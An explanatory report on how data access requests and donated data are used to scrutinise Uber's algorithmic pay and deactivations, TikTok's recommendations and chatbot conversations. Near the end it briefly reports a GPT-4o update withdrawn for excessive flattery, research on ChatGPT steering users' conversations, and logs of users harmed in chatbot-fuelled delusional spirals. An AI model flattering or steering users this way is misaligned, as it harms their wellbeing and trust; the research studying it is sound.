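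Roughly four in five requests get some response, and perhaps half get a prompt and adequate one. These rates come from small studies of many organisations, so they are a poor guide to how a single company will behave. A company usually handles all its requests the same way, so researchers studying one employer may get nearly every file or almost none.

### The Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam

When their access requests failed, drivers from the UK took Uber and its competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam, with the support of Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and the Ola company they sued was Dutch.

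The drivers wanted their ratings, their internal profiles and the tags that the companies had attached to them. They also wanted to know how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers in the Ola case said they needed the data to organise and build collective bargaining power. The companies objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and Uber argued that its anti-fraud systems would stop working if drivers knew the details.

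In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that drivers did not need a special reason to request their data from Uber, but it ordered the company to supply only anonymised ratings and refused the requests for profiles, tags and pricing information. The drivers did better against Ola. The court found that software alone had made deductions from one driver's earnings, and Eurofound, an EU agency, records that Ola had to disclose the information behind its earnings profiles and fraud scores. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' supporters complained that the court expected drivers to show that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation of it.

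The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed this in three judgments on 4 April 2023. It gave Uber one month to provide access or pay penalties, and held that a PDF did not count as a machine-readable format (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). TaxiPoint reports that drivers were also entitled to the internal profiles and performance tags.

According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, the court required the companies to explain a decision by disclosing the factors in it and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets could justify withholding some details, but withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

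The court limited this duty to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš criticises this limit because Article 15 can be read more broadly, as the Austrian data protection authority had done in 2020. The deactivated Uber drivers still won because the court found that Uber's human reviews were no more than "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). That outcome depended on evidence about those particular reviews.

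Getting the explanations took another lawsuit. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had told two deactivated drivers nothing about the automated flags that had triggered the reviews of their accounts. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied only more information about the human reviews that the appeal court had already dismissed. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the accounts.

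A third driver received an explanation that the court accepted. As described in *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), an automated rule looked at three things:

- how many cancelled rides had earned him a cancellation fee
- how many rides he had completed
- the ratio of cancelled to completed rides over a given period

An Uber driver had collected an unusual number of cancellation fees in a short time, so a rule flagged possible fraud. He asked what ratio triggered the flag. The court let Uber withhold it because drivers who knew the ratio could cheat while staying just below it.

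The driver can use this explanation to check Uber's count of his rides and to argue that passengers caused the cancellations, but not to check whether Uber applied the same limit to everyone. The CJEU later suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company might state how different data would have changed the result, which would let him estimate the undisclosed limit closely. Under the same ruling, a driver today could ask an authority or court to examine the limit.

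Requests by French Uber drivers led to a much larger penalty. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped the drivers seek data about algorithmic decisions that affected them. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority (CNIL's *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over the case and first fined Uber €10 million, partly for making access to data unnecessarily complicated, for example with a request form that was hard to find (Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*).

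In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a further €824.99 million. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has ended the violations and has appealed (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

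The Amsterdam drivers sought explanations of their own cases, while the French complaint led to findings about how Uber treated drivers generally. A regulator can demand internal records that no access request covers. A pooled complaint may therefore achieve more than individual lawsuits for a group that suspects a general practice, though the French drivers waited six years for the main decision.

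### What 258 drivers' files showed about Uber's pay

Uber used to calculate UK fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole UK. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on location, time, the likelihood of cancellation and factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, but still included that amount in its replies to access requests.

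Binns and colleagues used replies that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024. They calculated hourly pay from all payments and charges, and worked out Uber's share by comparing each fare with the matching payment to the driver. The hourly pay figures do not subtract costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Measure | Before | After | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | The year before and the year after dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation |
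| Average hourly pay, Uber's definition of work | £37.01 | £35.91 | The same |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% | The old fixed rate and trips since February 2023 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% | The same |
| Fare revenue left after the driver's pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 | January 2020 to February 2022, and March 2023 to October 2024 |

Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable, and the mean share per trip supports this. Its revenue per hour still rose by 38% because it took larger shares of more expensive trips. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 in fares, or 34%. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Binns and colleagues mention adjusting the pay figures for inflation but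 don't mention adjusting the revenue figures, so inflation may account for part of the 38%.

Of the 114 drivers with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers describe this as a steeper fall than among all drivers, but their figures for all drivers show a larger fall, so the claim that established drivers lost most is doubtful. Waiting time also increased, and in most months since 2023 drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

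The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how much of the variation in another year's pay they explained. A model trained on 2021 data explained 84% of the variation in 2022, while one trained on 2022 data predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. The researchers concluded that drivers' accumulated knowledge may no longer help them. But in the same results, a model trained on 2017 data explained 79% of the variation in 2023, and one trained on 2019 data explained 83% in 2024. The drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from the models rather than from Uber's pricing.

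The researchers also could not show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and several drivers blamed a wave of new recruits. Because of the missing year of fares, the figures for Uber's share omit the 12 months just before the change. The 258 volunteers were a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK.

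The files also don't show how the algorithm sets pay, only the price of each trip. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company had moved towards "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver", so it matters whether Uber offers some drivers less because of their past behaviour. Drivers whose pay held up had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered. The software may have rewarded them for this, or they may simply have spent less time waiting. To separate these explanations, researchers would need Uber's pricing inputs, or an experiment in which similar drivers accept different proportions of their offers.

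### Whether pooled requests can reveal discrimination

The pay study partly answers a common objection to using access requests for scrutiny, which is that an individual right is poorly suited to revealing discrimination against groups. By combining drivers' data, the study found that 93 of 114 drivers had lost pay and that Uber took its largest shares from the most expensive trips. No driver could have learned this from their own file alone.

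Showing discrimination by sex or ethnicity is harder. Only 4% of the drivers in the sample (about ten people) were women, which is too few for a reliable comparison with men. Trip records do not show ethnicity, so organisers would have to ask participants for it and recruit enough people from each group.

Other comparisons need no extra information. The files record when people work, so drivers who pool their files could check whether software suspends night-shift drivers more often than others. But if suspended night-shift drivers were more likely to join the pool than suspended day-shift drivers, the software would look biased even if it treated both groups alike. Organisers can reduce this risk by recruiting from a full list of union members, or by enrolling drivers before any suspension and following them over time.

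Collecting many responses does not guarantee that a project will answer its original question. OpenSCHUFA collected thousands of responses to look for bias in credit scoring, but Asghari and colleagues credit it instead with producing evidence that SCHUFA was breaking the rules on access.

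## How a data donation study is run

TikTok users can request their data from the app's settings menu and usually get it within days, whereas Uber drivers needed a non-profit to press the company for theirs. When data exports are this easy to get, researchers can ask hundreds of strangers to donate them. Data donation has therefore become a common way to study recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts each user sees.

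### From the request to the donation

A participant usually joins through a survey, which asks whether she uses the service and would be willing to donate data from it. If she agrees, the rest goes roughly like this:

1. She requests the export, choosing a machine-readable format and, where the service allows it, the types of data and the period to include.
2. She waits for the service to prepare the file, which often takes a few days.
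3. She downloads the file before the link expires.
4. She opens the file in a donation tool, which extracts the fields that the study needs. This happens on her own phone or computer.
5. She looks through the extracted data and deletes anything she does not want to share.
6. She consents and sends the rest to the researchers.

Donating data can be difficult for participants. In *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, Keusch (2025) asked Dutch people aged 50 or over for step counts or travel distances recorded by their phones. The instructions had nine steps for Apple's health app and 17 for Samsung's.

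The researchers first request their own exports to see what the files contain. They choose the fields that answer their question, write a script to extract them, and test it on files from different devices and in different languages. Google translates file names into the user's language, according to *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024), so a script that works on an English export may find nothing in a German one.

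Researchers rarely have to build the donation tool themselves. Port, the Data Donation Module and OSD2F are open-source programs that they can adapt to different services. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) compares these programs with more specialised tools such as Dona, which handles messages from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

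Once the donations arrive, the researchers often have to add information from elsewhere. TikTok's viewing history, for example, consists of links and times, with no description of the videos. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) looked up the 4.9 million videos that their 347 donors had watched and found details for 83% of them. The rest were no longer public, in some cases because TikTok had deleted them. This would be a bigger problem for a study of harmful videos, which TikTok is supposed to delete.

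### Local extraction and other people's data

A TikTok export can include private messages, a phone number, purchases and the IP address of every login. If participants uploaded the whole file, the researchers would hold all of this even if they only wanted to know which videos people watched. With local extraction, the viewing history is picked out on the participant's own device. The researchers never receive the other data, so they cannot leak or misuse it. Some risk remains, because a viewing history can reveal someone's health or sexuality. The full export may also stay in the participant's downloads folder, so the study's instructions should tell participants to delete it.

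Exports also contain data about people who never agreed to take part, such as the participant's followers and the people they exchanged messages with. The participant's consent does not cover these people, and a university that receives their data has its own duties towards them as a controller. The simplest solution is to have the script drop these fields. If a study needs some of them, the script can keep only names on a prepared list. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, studied how people engage with news, so their tool kept the names of news outlets that a participant followed and replaced all other account names with a placeholder.

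Dona keeps only the times and lengths of messages, under anonymous identifiers. Researchers can use these to measure whether one person does most of the talking, but not to tell support from hostility. Zhao and colleagues argue that some questions can only be answered with the text itself. Researchers who collect text should remove names on the participant's device, restrict access to what they receive and set a date for deleting it. They should also expect automatic removal to miss some identifying details, such as a nickname or a description of someone's job.

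Letting participants delete entries protects them, but it can leave large gaps in the data. Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, collected donations from members of a German online panel in 2024 and again in 2025. In the first round, 13% of donors deleted something, mostly searches, comments and lists of accounts. People who deleted entries from a category of Facebook data removed about 80% of that category on average. The average age of donors who deleted data was 31, compared with 38 for other donors.

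No participants deleted anything from their TikTok viewing history at the review stage. This is convenient for studies of recommender systems, but participants may have kept everything because they couldn't tell from a list of links what the videos were about. Showing video titles would make consent better informed and would probably lead to more deletions.

The way researchers ask for each kind of data may also affect how much participants share. Zannettou and colleagues paid $5 for the TikTok viewing history and usually $1 for each optional field, and at least 95% of participants agreed to share each field. *Sensitive data donation in practice* (2025) describes a project in which users of a menstrual tracking app had to tick each type of data themselves, and 18 of 35 withheld at least one. Menstrual records are more sensitive than most TikTok data, so the way of asking was probably not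 the only reason for the difference.

### How many people donate

Most people asked to donate their data do not. Keusch recorded how many people dropped out at each stage among members of a long-running Dutch survey panel, who received €5 for a successful donation.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to the survey | 2,345 | |
| Answered the survey | 2,086 | 89% |
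| Had a suitable phone and received the request | 1,883 | 90% |
| Said they were willing to donate | 606 | 32% |
| Started the donation in Port | 354 | 58% |
| Donated data | 256 | 72% |

Overall, 11% of the people invited donated. Fewer people typically donate than say they will. In two German experiments by Hase and Haim, 63% and 52% of participants said they would donate social media data, but only 20% and 12% did. Researchers should therefore not plan a study around what people say in a pilot survey.

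Suppose a researcher wants 200 usable TikTok histories. She can work backwards from published rates:

- **Usable files.** Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, needed at least 1,000 videos per person, and 220 of 347 donors (63%) had that many. At this rate she needs 316 donations.
- **Donations.** In Wedel and Ohme's first round, 49 of the 845 TikTok users who completed the survey (5.8%) donated their TikTok data. She therefore needs about 5,450 TikTok users to complete hers.
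- **Survey responses.** If 89% of those invited respond, as in Keusch's study, she has to invite about 6,100 TikTok users.

That is roughly 30 invitations for each usable history. The estimate depends heavily on the rates. If 12% of respondents donated, as in Keusch's study, she would need only about 2,900 invitations. But an 89% response rate is exceptional, and people outside survey panels are much less likely to respond. A small pilot that includes the actual donation would give her better figures than any of these studies.

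Following people over time is harder still. In Wedel and Ohme's study, 68% of first-round donors did not donate again six months later. Facebook also changed the format of its export during the study, which broke the script for an unknown number of second-round donations.

### Who donates, and what changes their minds

Keusch found that men, people with more education and people who trusted government and research institutions were more willing to donate. Among those willing, Android users were over 20 percentage points less likely than iPhone owners to start. Among those who started, only age clearly predicted whether they finished.

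By the end, the share of highly educated people was 17 percentage points higher among donors than in the survey sample. Donors also reported better health and fewer physical limitations, so their step counts would overstate how active older people are.

Donors can differ from other users in ways that bias studies of recommender systems. Hase and Haim's donors had better technical skills than the other participants and leaned further left, and in the larger experiment they also used social media more. If heavy users have more personalised feeds, a sample of donors will make personalisation look stronger than it is for most people. Weighting can correct for known differences such as age, but not for differences the researchers did not measure.

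It is less clear whether distrust keeps people away. *The blind spot in data donations* (Strycharz, Meppelink and colleagues, 2024) found that age and digital skills were related to donation, while privacy concerns and trust were not. With 289 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. When Keusch asked people why they had refused, 27% of answers mentioned expected difficulties with the process, 21% privacy and 20% doubts that the data would be useful.

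These answers suggest that help and better explanations should raise donation rates, but experiments have not found that they do. Hase and Haim offered some people a personal analysis of their media use and showed others a video about how donations could help society, but neither raised donation rates. Technical help from a member of the research team seemed to lower them. Of the students who had no help, 24% donated, compared with 19% of those who had help requesting their data and 16% of those who had help uploading them. However, the help was compulsory and could mean making an appointment, so optional help might still be useful. The experiment also had fewer participants than planned.

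In Keusch's study, showing people an example of the data made them 5 points less willing to donate. Researchers may want to show one anyway, since people who refuse after seeing what they would share have made a better-informed choice.

Asking for less data is a promising way to get more participants to finish. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants requested one year of Facebook or Instagram data and others requested their whole account history. Those who requested their whole history were less likely to finish, which the researchers attribute mainly to the longer wait for bigger files. But a shorter period can change what a measure means. For example, a list of accounts followed in the past year leaves out those a person began following earlier.

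Hase and Haim cite earlier studies in which paying people increased participation. Payment also attracts people the researchers did not intend to recruit. Zannettou and colleagues advertised on Facebook to users in the United States and shared the study on Twitter, but 52% of their participants were in Africa. They also received 31 duplicate or near-duplicate donations under different email addresses, which they caught before paying anyone by measuring how much each pair of viewing histories overlapped.

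### What donated histories showed about TikTok's recommendations

Vombatkere and colleagues used the histories that Zannettou and colleagues had collected in early 2022 to estimate how much of a TikTok feed is personalised. They divided the first 1,000 videos in each of the 220 longer histories into "exploit" videos, which matched something the user had already shown interest in, and "explore" videos, which did not. They used these groups because a recommender system has to balance giving people what they like with trying out new topics on them.

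The researchers could not see why TikTok had chosen a video, so they inferred it from what came before. After removing generic hashtags such as #fyp and grouping similar ones together, they labelled a video "exploit" if at least one of these was true:

- it had the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos
- it shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end
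- it shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had marked as a favourite, or that came from an account they followed

Some videos will match by chance because popular hashtags are so common. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the videos between users, so that each artificial history mixed many people's feeds. About 20% of videos in the shuffled histories still matched, compared with a little over 50% in the real ones. The researchers concluded that TikTok exploits users' known interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations, with the lower figure allowing for chance matches.

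The researchers also ran five automated accounts that decided whether to watch, like or follow regardless of what the video was about. About 31% of these accounts' videos matched, a lower share than for real users, as expected if the method detects real interests. But the automated accounts used TikTok's website almost a year after the donors' data ended, so changes to the algorithm could explain part of the gap.

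The researchers' second check, a personalisation score for each video, is less convincing. The score is ρ = 1 − k/m, where m is the number of users and k is the number of other users for whom the video would have received the same label at the same point in their history. "Exploit" videos scored 0.83 on average, which the researchers took as confirmation that TikTok had chosen them for particular users. But if a random video matches about 20% of histories by chance, a video that matched a user's history only by chance would also score about 0.8.

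The study also compared 40 users with highly personalised feeds and 40 whose feeds were less personalised. The first group liked 14% of their videos, and 30% of the videos in their feeds came from accounts they followed. For the second group, the figures were 3% and 2%. The researchers concluded that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation. The reasoning is partly circular because their definition of personalisation counts matches with liked videos and followed accounts. Someone who likes more videos gives the method more chances to find a match, even if TikTok ignores likes. However, the conclusion agrees with an earlier test-account study, which is better evidence because the testers controlled what each account did.

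Zannettou and colleagues had analysed the same donations to see how people's use changed. The average number of videos watched per day rose from 107 on the first day to more than 200 after 80 days, while the share watched to the end stayed stable. They suggested that TikTok may prioritise keeping people on the app over showing videos they will finish. However, every donor was still using TikTok, so people who had lost interest and left were missing. On the first day in their files, donors also followed 40 accounts on average, which suggests that many histories began some time after the person joined. The same problem affects Vombatkere and colleagues' claim to describe users' first 1,000 videos on TikTok.

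TikTok's data export doesn't record how the user came to a video, so a clip that a friend sent looks the same as one that TikTok recommended. This limits what anyone can infer about the algorithm.

Second, a donated history leaves out the videos that TikTok could have shown but didn't. Suppose 40% of a donor's videos are about football. TikTok may have learned that she likes football, or it may be showing football to everyone during a World Cup. Comparing her with other donors helps to separate these explanations. But all the donated histories would contain few videos about a protest whether TikTok rarely recommended them to anyone or few people had made them. To tell the difference, researchers would need the list of videos the algorithm chose from and how it ranked them. TikTok holds those records, and the vetted-access route exists for internal data of this kind.

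Testers can avoid part of the problem by creating the interest themselves. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers searched TikTok for a topic from a test account, watched the first 25 videos and then recorded the next 200 in its feed. For both cooking and sports betting, 89 of the 200 (44.5%) were on topic. At the same time, a comparison account skipped every video. The result falls within Vombatkere and colleagues' range, but the two studies count different things, so the match may be a coincidence. The test shows how quickly TikTok can respond to a clear interest, whereas donated data come from feeds shaped by real people's mixed interests.

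Wedel and Ohme's work, though not about personalisation, shows how difficult it would be to repeat the earlier analysis. When they wrote, TikTok's export typically covered only three months of viewing and Instagram's only seven days, whereas the 2022 donations went back as far as July 2020. A researcher who wants to follow a feed for a year now has to ask the same people for their data several times, and most of them will drop out.

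### Where exports fall short of the law

Hase and colleagues pooled the experience of 12 donation projects that ran between 2018 and 2024, most of them in Western Europe. They also requested exports from six platforms and identified 14 problems, which they grouped under three GDPR requirements: access must be easy, the data must be understandable, and the copy must be complete.

Some platforms make it awkward for users to obtain their data. In May 2024, YouTube and X users could request their exports only in a browser, though many people mainly use the apps. X sometimes asked for a copy of an identity document. Facebook and Instagram made the file available for only four days, and WhatsApp users had to export each chat separately. These obstacles make a study's sample less representative, because people with weaker technical skills are more likely to give up.

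The files are hard to understand even when people get them. YouTube's viewing history mixes advertisements with videos the user chose. A field may list a post as "seen" without specifying whether the post had to stay on the screen for a second or simply appear. Google's location data listed a 200-kilometre journey as a half-hour walk, and the researchers could not correct such errors because Google did not explain how it worked out the mode of travel.

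The most serious problem for scrutiny of recommender systems is missing data. Exports often leave out time spent on the service or posts that users saw but did not interact with. Facebook and X used to omit such posts but later included them, which Hase and colleagues take as a sign that the companies collect these data. In all 12 projects, researchers could not tell whether the exports were complete, because the platforms did not publish a list of what they hold. Researchers can test for completeness, but this takes a lot of work.

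Some of the 14 problems are not clear breaches. The right of access does not explicitly require a machine-readable file, and no court has ruled that four days is too short a time to download one. Hase and colleagues also run donation studies and would benefit from stricter rules. Their case is strongest on missing data, since Article 15 covers all the personal data a company holds, including data its download tool leaves out. A participant who finds a gap can send an access request for the rest, though few volunteers will do this for someone else's research.

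They propose four changes:

- a permanent link for requesting data from any device, with files available for at least 30 days
- public documentation of every field, with 30 days' notice of changes
- complete data, including what users saw and whether the platform recommended it
- a way for users to authorise researchers to receive the data directly from the platform

The last would increase participation the most, because it would remove the steps at which many willing people give up. The third would fix the first gap in the TikTok study by letting researchers separate recommended videos from those that came from friends or searches. A full record of what users saw would still omit the videos that the algorithm evaluated but did not select.

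### Browser extensions and screen recording

Researchers can also record what people see as they see it. Participants can install a browser extension, a small program that copies parts of the pages they visit. *Sensitive data donation in practice* describes one that collected the titles and comment counts of public posts in people's Facebook feeds. Screen recording captures images from a phone or computer, and software then has to turn those images into text or recognisable posts.

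| | Data donation | Browser extension | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | The past, as far back as the export goes | From installation onwards | From installation onwards |
| Use of phone apps | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Posts the user scrolled past | Often missing | Yes, if the extension records them | Yes |
| Items the algorithm considered but did not send | No | No | No |
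| Can knowing about the study change behaviour? | Not what people did before they heard of it | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping out other people's data | Fairly easy, by dropping fields | Possible, by copying only some parts of a page | Difficult, because private messages may appear at any time |

The choice between donated exports, browser extensions and recordings depends mainly on the research question. A researcher studying how feeds differed before and after a past election needs donated exports, because nobody was recording at the time. An extension or a recording is usually better for studying which posts people ignored. Hase and Haim report that fewer people take part in donation studies than in tracking studies, such as those that use browser extensions, so a donation study may need more invitations to get the same number of participants.

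Researchers can also check the methods against each other. If participants install an extension for two weeks and then donate an export covering the same period, researchers can see which videos appeared on their screens but not in the file. For a service that people use mostly on their phones, researchers would have to ask participants to use the website during those two weeks, or record their screens instead.

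## Studying chatbots through conversations donated by users

A chatbot export contains the text of the conversations, including the chatbot's replies, while TikTok's export lists links to videos. The chatbot export is therefore a more direct record of what the system did, and its conversations were not written as tests.

### What a chatbot export contains

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can download their conversations, but the details differ. The table is based on the companies' instructions: OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*.

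| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to request it | Settings or OpenAI's privacy portal | Settings on the website or desktop app, but not the phone apps | Google's download page, Takeout |
| Waiting time | Up to 7 days | Usually a small delay | Usually the same day, sometimes a few days |
| How long the link works | 24 hours for requests made in settings | 24 hours, and possibly only once | 7 days |
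| Main contents | Conversations, files and account data | Conversations, account data and any voice recordings shared with Anthropic | Chats, uploads and generated media |
| Main gaps | Deleted chats; no self-service export from Business, Enterprise or Healthcare accounts | Original uploaded files; Team and Enterprise members need their organisation's permission | Possibly changes made after the request |

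Instructions for participants have to specify which data to export. Someone who ticks only "Gemini" on Google's export page gets their Gems (customised versions of the chatbot) but no chats, because Google files the chats under "My Activity". A study of ChatGPT exports will also miss most of what people do on their employers' accounts, because of restrictions on those accounts.

ChatGPT's file also gives the time of each message and the user's ratings of replies. *ChatGPT Export Format*, a software developer's guide, explains that editing a message creates a new branch of the conversation and leaves the old one in the file. A script that ignores the branches will mix replies to different versions of a question. The file can show the memories ChatGPT stored about a person for later use. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied these memories through donated conversations, which record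 each time ChatGPT used its internal tool to save one.

None of these guides lists the decisions of safety filters or the system instructions (the standing text a provider adds to each conversation). The exact model version is usually missing too. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a guide to converting exports, lists a model label for each message only "if present", and a label such as GPT-4o can cover several versions. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. If replies change from one week to the next, a researcher can't tell from the file whether OpenAI changed the model, the instructions or a filter.

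An access request may fill part of this gap. If a filter flagged a user's message and the company kept a record linked to the account, that record is data about the user, so Article 15 covers it. Article 15 does not cover system instructions, because they are the same for many users and are not about any of them.

Some files can contain more than the user saw. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, exports made by an organisation's administrator include three draft replies to each prompt, although Gemini shows the user only one by default. A researcher counting harmful replies in such a file could include some that nobody had read.

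Donated conversations can also get donors into trouble. De Schipper, a research engineer, describes a Utrecht University study in which 15 humanities students donated their ChatGPT histories, which might have revealed cheating. The university promised in writing never to make the researchers hand over the data for fraud or plagiarism cases.

### InVivoGPT: three years of conversations from 300 people

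For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected about 825,000 interactions from 300 people, counting a user's message and ChatGPT's reply as one interaction. The conversations in the dataset, InVivoGPT, run from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and accepted only ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants received $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and optional files. The researchers did not collect the file containing names and contact details.

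Half the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The researchers describe the donations as an exercise of GDPR rights, but the GDPR generally does not cover people using ChatGPT in the United States. The American participants could take part because OpenAI offers them the same download, so a similar study in the US depends on weaker state laws or on the company choosing to offer the download.

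GPT-4o labelled the conversations. To check its labels, the researchers labelled 50 conversations by hand, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. The human labellers sometimes disagreed with each other too, and the researchers consider many of the labels highly subjective.

Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance (9.4%), roleplay (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). The researchers compared conversations with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. With GPT-4o, the share of conversations about health was 33% higher, the share about mental health was 19% higher, and the share about programming was 52% lower. Individuals also used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics over time. Their average score on a standard diversity index rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025, roughly equivalent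 to going from three equally common topics to five or six.

The researchers suggest that people came to trust and rely on ChatGPT more. The entry rules could produce some of this trend, because someone who tried ChatGPT for a month and gave up could not take part. People may also have had more conversations per month later on, which would let them cover more topics. Comparing months with similar numbers of conversations would show how much of the increase remains.

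The same caution applies to companionship. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%, but companionship grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's interactions. Many companion conversations may also have been games or fiction, since 43% of them were roleplay.

To study who steers the conversation, the researchers looked at replies that ended with a follow-up question, a suggestion or a request for more information. Users went along with ChatGPT in 18.3% of interactions and did not in 24.6%. In the other 57.1%, ChatGPT's reply did not end in any of these ways. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards.

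Longer conversations explain some of that rise, because they give users more chances to follow a suggestion. If users follow a suggestion in 10% of interactions, the chance that they do so at least once is 19% in a conversation with two interactions and 47% in one with six. But users also followed suggestions in a larger share of individual interactions, so length doesn't explain the whole rise.

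"Steering" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured. If ChatGPT asks which programming language someone is using and they answer, that counts as successful steering. Someone who ignores a suggestion by closing the app is not counted as resisting it, because the method only assesses replies. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT began to prompt people more and that they often responded, but weak evidence that it led them to subjects they would not have chosen.

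Donated conversations also contain personal data about people who did not agree to take part. In InVivoGPT, details about family and friends were among the most common kinds of personal data that users disclosed. This contradicts an early argument for sharing chatbot data in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*, which urged AI companies to make donation easy, partly on the grounds that chatbots lack the "social component" that complicates privacy on social media.

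### How much 300 people can tell researchers

The 825,000 interactions make InVivoGPT look more precise than it is. Each participant supplied about 2,750 on average, and one person's interactions tend to be alike. A programmer, for example, often asks about code. Statisticians measure this likeness with the within-person correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two interactions from the same person are no more alike than two from different people, and 1 if all of a person's interactions are the same on whatever the study measures.

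The effective sample size is the number of unrelated interactions that would give equally precise results:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of interactions and m is the number per person. If ρ is 0.05, the result is 825,000 / (1 + 2,749 × 0.05), or about 6,000. A finding such as "18% of interactions" then has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.08 points if the 825,000 interactions were unrelated.

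The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the right value depends on the question. At 0.01 the effective size is about 29,000, and at 0.2 it is about 1,500. Roleplay probably has a high correlation because some people do a lot of it and most do none. Heavy users reduce the effective size further. The number of conversations per person varied widely in InVivoGPT, and if the number of interactions per person varied as much, the effective size of 6,000 would fall to about 2,600.

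If every participant had supplied twice as many interactions, the effective sample size would still be about 6,000, but twice as many participants would have doubled it. Recruiting more people is therefore usually a better use of a limited budget than asking for longer histories, unless the study is about how individuals change.

Suppose a researcher looks for a rare harm in the histories of 300 randomly chosen users and finds no cases. If the harm affects a share p of all users, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the harm affects no more than about 1% of users. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of users examined.

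The researcher wants to know how many people suffer the harm, and she has observed only 300 people, so the relevant rate is 3 in 300, or 1%. Dividing 3 by 825,000 instead would wrongly suggest that almost nobody is affected. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 1% is millions of people.

The rule also assumes that affected users are as likely to be in the sample as everyone else, which is doubtful for volunteers. If people who had suffered the harm were a quarter as likely to donate, the upper limit would rise from 1% to nearly 4%. If they never donated, because they had deleted their chats or were too unwell, the sample could not show how common the harm is. A larger sample does not solve this problem. For the rule to hold, the researcher must also be able to recognise the harm in a log, and GPT-4o's error rates in InVivoGPT suggest that automated labelling would miss some cases.

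### Logs from people who report harm

Researchers can study a rare harm by recruiting people who say they have experienced it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Relatives supplied some of the logs, and in one case the user had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

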